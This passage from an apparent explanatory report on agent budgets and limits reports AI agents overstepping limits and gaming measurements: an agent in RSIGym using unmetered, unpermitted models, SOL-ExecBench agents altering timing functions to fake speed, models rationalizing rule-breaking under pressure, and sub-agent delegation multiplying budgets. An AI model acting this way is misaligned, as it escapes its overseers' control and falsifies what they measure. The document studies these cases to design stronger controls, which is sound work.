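| Repeated rules | 40.9 | – | 51.1 |
| Self-criticism | 33.4 | – | 52.9 |
| Pressure isolation | 35.4 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

Isolation is the only remedy that helped every model the researchers tried it on, but it made a large difference only to Gemini. Repeating the rules helped Qwen more than isolation did. Comparing the drop in rule-following from low to high pressure overstates isolation's benefit to Qwen. The drop was 4.7 points with isolation and 13 without it, but about two-thirds of that difference arises because isolated Qwen kept fewer rules even under low pressure.

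Self-criticism helped Qwen little and made GPT-4o slightly worse. The researchers suggest that a capable model uses the extra thought to make a better excuse for breaking rules. They had GPT-4o rate how strongly each model's reasoning justified breaking rules, and the ratings rose from 1.6 out of 5 for the smallest model to 4.6 for GPT-4o. This fits their explanation, though a model may not be a reliable judge of its own reasoning. In preliminary tests, having a separate program check each plan before the agent acted improved results by only 3.2%.

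In PropensityBench, giving the prohibited tool a harmless-sounding name while keeping the warnings raised its use under pressure from 46.9% to 64.2% on average, and from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini. A team should therefore give dangerous tools alarming names or, better still, withhold them so that an agent can't misuse them under any amount of pressure.

A visible countdown helps an agent wind down its work but may also pressure it, though it would put little pressure on agents that ignore their budgets, as Ramp's did. If the scaffold hides the countdown, the agent may be halfway through a migration when the run ends. The team could instead show the countdown and tell the agent that unfinished work with a clear note is an acceptable result. This would remove the demand to finish while still telling the agent how much time is left, but none of these studies tested it.

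### The time limit that The AI Scientist changed

The best-known story of an AI system exceeding its limits is partly a misunderstanding. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, which uses a language model to propose research ideas, edit and run experiments, and write papers about the results. Sakana reported that when some experiments took too long, the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making its code faster. Sakana presented this as the system modifying its own code, and people concerned about AI safety cited it as an early warning.

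Sakana's released code suggests a less dramatic explanation. The time limit appears to have been in the experiment file, which the system had instructions to edit. The released instructions don't mention the time limit. In the released version, the limit is instead in the controlling program, which the system apparently can't change.

The published screenshots seem to come from an earlier version and don't match any of the released records, so some uncertainty remains. But on this evidence, the system changed one setting among many in a file it had permission to change. Other incidents from the same project have similarly ordinary explanations. In one, the system made an experiment restart itself, probably because an instruction didn't make clear who was supposed to run it. In another, it wasted storage by saving far too many copies of its work.

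The case is still useful to designers. A limit inside a file that the agent edits is at best advisory, and it isn't even advisory if nobody tells the agent about it. The wasted storage shows that a limit on one resource doesn't protect the others, since Tuesday's agent could fill the team's disks well within eight hours.

### Spending off the meter

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, October 2026) describes an environment in which AI agents try to improve another AI system by changing its training data, training settings or scaffold. In the main experiment, an agent could spend $500 per run on training, testing and using other models. A central service checked the agent's permissions and remaining budget before every request, recorded the cost afterward, and could stop a training job when the money ran out.

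Shortly after one run began, Claude Opus 5 found a way to use models that the budget didn't meter. It checked that its balance stayed the same and used models that the experiment didn't permit. A separate AI agent monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from their results. By then Claude had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents.

The sum is trivial, but a shortage of money can't have been the reason, because the agent had spent very little of its $500. Across the completed runs of the main experiment, the six models spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of their allowances. So a larger budget would probably not have prevented this. The agent also had an objective, to raise another system's scores, and cheap access to more models could have helped. It is unknown whether an agent with no objective would have looked for such access.

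This was one of 42 runs that Meng and colleagues report. The central service worked as intended for everything that passed through it. The gap existed because the researchers paid for the agent's own reasoning separately, outside the budget. The monitor caught the agent using that gap. In another run, without internet access, an agent tried to arrange an evaluation that would have let it record the test requests, but the network rules, a hard limit, blocked it.

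Agents can also tamper with time measurements. In *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them run faster. In 3.3% of submissions, the code altered the timing functions so the programs appeared faster than they were. Another 2.5% hid some of the work from the timer. Reward hacking of all kinds affected 14.5% of submissions.

These agents falsified the speed of their programs, which was their score, rather than the time they spent working. They also had fixed time and cost budgets, but the study doesn't report any attempt to exceed them. Still, an agent that can alter one clock can probably alter another it can access. The NVIDIA researchers responded by checking whether a submission had changed the important timing functions and by running each submission in a separate process. Tuesday's team should likewise keep the clock for the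 eight-hour limit outside the agent's environment.

### Ten agents, ten allowances

An agent can also use delegation to exceed a team's budget without breaking any limit. Suppose the team allows two million tokens per agent, and one agent starts ten sub-agents. If each sub-agent has its own allowance of that size, together they can use 20 million tokens. If each of them starts ten more, the next layer can use 200 million.

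An agent can exceed other budgets in the same way by using sub-agents. Ten sub-agents can do 80 hours of work during an eight-hour night. If each may change 30 files, together they can change 300. Ten sub-agents that take 100 steps each create as many chances for harm as one agent that takes 1,000.

Sub-agents can also undermine effort ratios. Suppose the main agent uses 100,000 tokens, 80% of them on consolidation, while its sub-agents use 900,000 on new ideas. The main agent has kept to its ratio, but only 8% of all tokens went to consolidation.

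*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with an example of agents running without a budget. In late 2025, two agents in a research system got stuck in a loop of asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for 11 days, and the bill came to $47,000.

Their solution is to give each agent a contract with seven parts. It specifies the input, the output, the tools, the resource limits, the time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping. An agent may give contracts to sub-agents, but only by dividing up its own allowance. For each resource, the amounts c that the n agents use must obey a conservation law:

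c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n ≤ B,

where B is the budget for the whole system. The rule applies at every level, so a sub-agent that hires others has to pay for them out of its own share. Docker's tool, described earlier, similarly makes agents under one budget share its limits.

The system can divide the budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each job, or by negotiation. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% as a reserve and returning anything an agent doesn't use to a shared pool:

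available = reserve + unused allowances of finished agents.

For example, a system with a budget of a million tokens might keep 100,000 in reserve and give three agents 300,000 each. If the first agent uses only 200,000, the reserve grows to 200,000. Another agent that needs 400,000 can then take the extra 100,000 from the reserve, and the total still can't exceed a million.

The total can slightly exceed the limit because the scaffold receives a model call's token count only after the call ends. The excess adds up when several agents work at once. If ten agents each start a 20,000-token call just before the pool runs out, they can exceed the limit by nearly 200,000 tokens. A cautious scaffold would cap the length of each response and reserve the most tokens a call could use before making it.

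### What the contracts achieved

Ye and Tan tested the conservation law, which says that agents' allowances must not add up to more than the total budget, on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent gathered information, another analyzed it and a third wrote a report, with a total budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan found no violations, but one agent used 56,000 tokens when its allowance was 40,000 before the software stopped it. The software ensures that the law holds when it hands out the allowances, but this doesn't guarantee that each agent stays within its allowance.

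In another experiment, one agent wrote code and a second tested it and asked for revisions. On 70 programming problems, pairs with a contract had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and could see how much they had used. Pairs without a contract had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contracts reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461.

The token ceiling probably had little to do with this, because the average pair with a contract used only 7% of it. The limit on rounds and the budget information are more likely causes, but the experiment changed all three together. The pairs with contracts also solved 37 problems, compared with 42 for the pairs without contracts. That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems may be too few to detect a real one.

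Contracts also made extreme results rarer. The standard deviation of token use was about 3,200 among pairs with a contract and about 73,000 among pairs without one. The latter was twice their average, so a few runs must have used far more tokens than the rest. In a smaller experiment on writing messages for emergencies, contracts cut token use by 23% with no significant loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the version with a contract finished.

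The remaining experiment shows that tight limits can reduce accuracy. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with an eight-second limit and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while one with 30 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%. The first ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles and the second on 10%.

All four experiments measured resource use, success or quality. None measured harm or checked whether agents with tight contracts cut corners. A contract also includes success criteria, so it combines a budget with an explicit objective rather than replacing the objective.

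A shared token pool can also produce the scarcity that leads to corner-cutting. If the first few sub-agents use most of the tokens, the last one may get the same assignment with a tenth of the tokens. To avoid this, the main agent should reduce the assignment when it reduces the allowance, or not start the last sub-agent.

The pool has to cover every way an agent can use resources. In RSIGym, a single service tracked everything in the budget, but the agent still found access to models outside the budget. If Tuesday's agent can start a job with an outside provider, that job won't count against the pool and may keep running after the scaffold has shut everything else down. The team should therefore make the scaffold the only way to start another agent, and give no sub-agent a permission that the main agent lacks.
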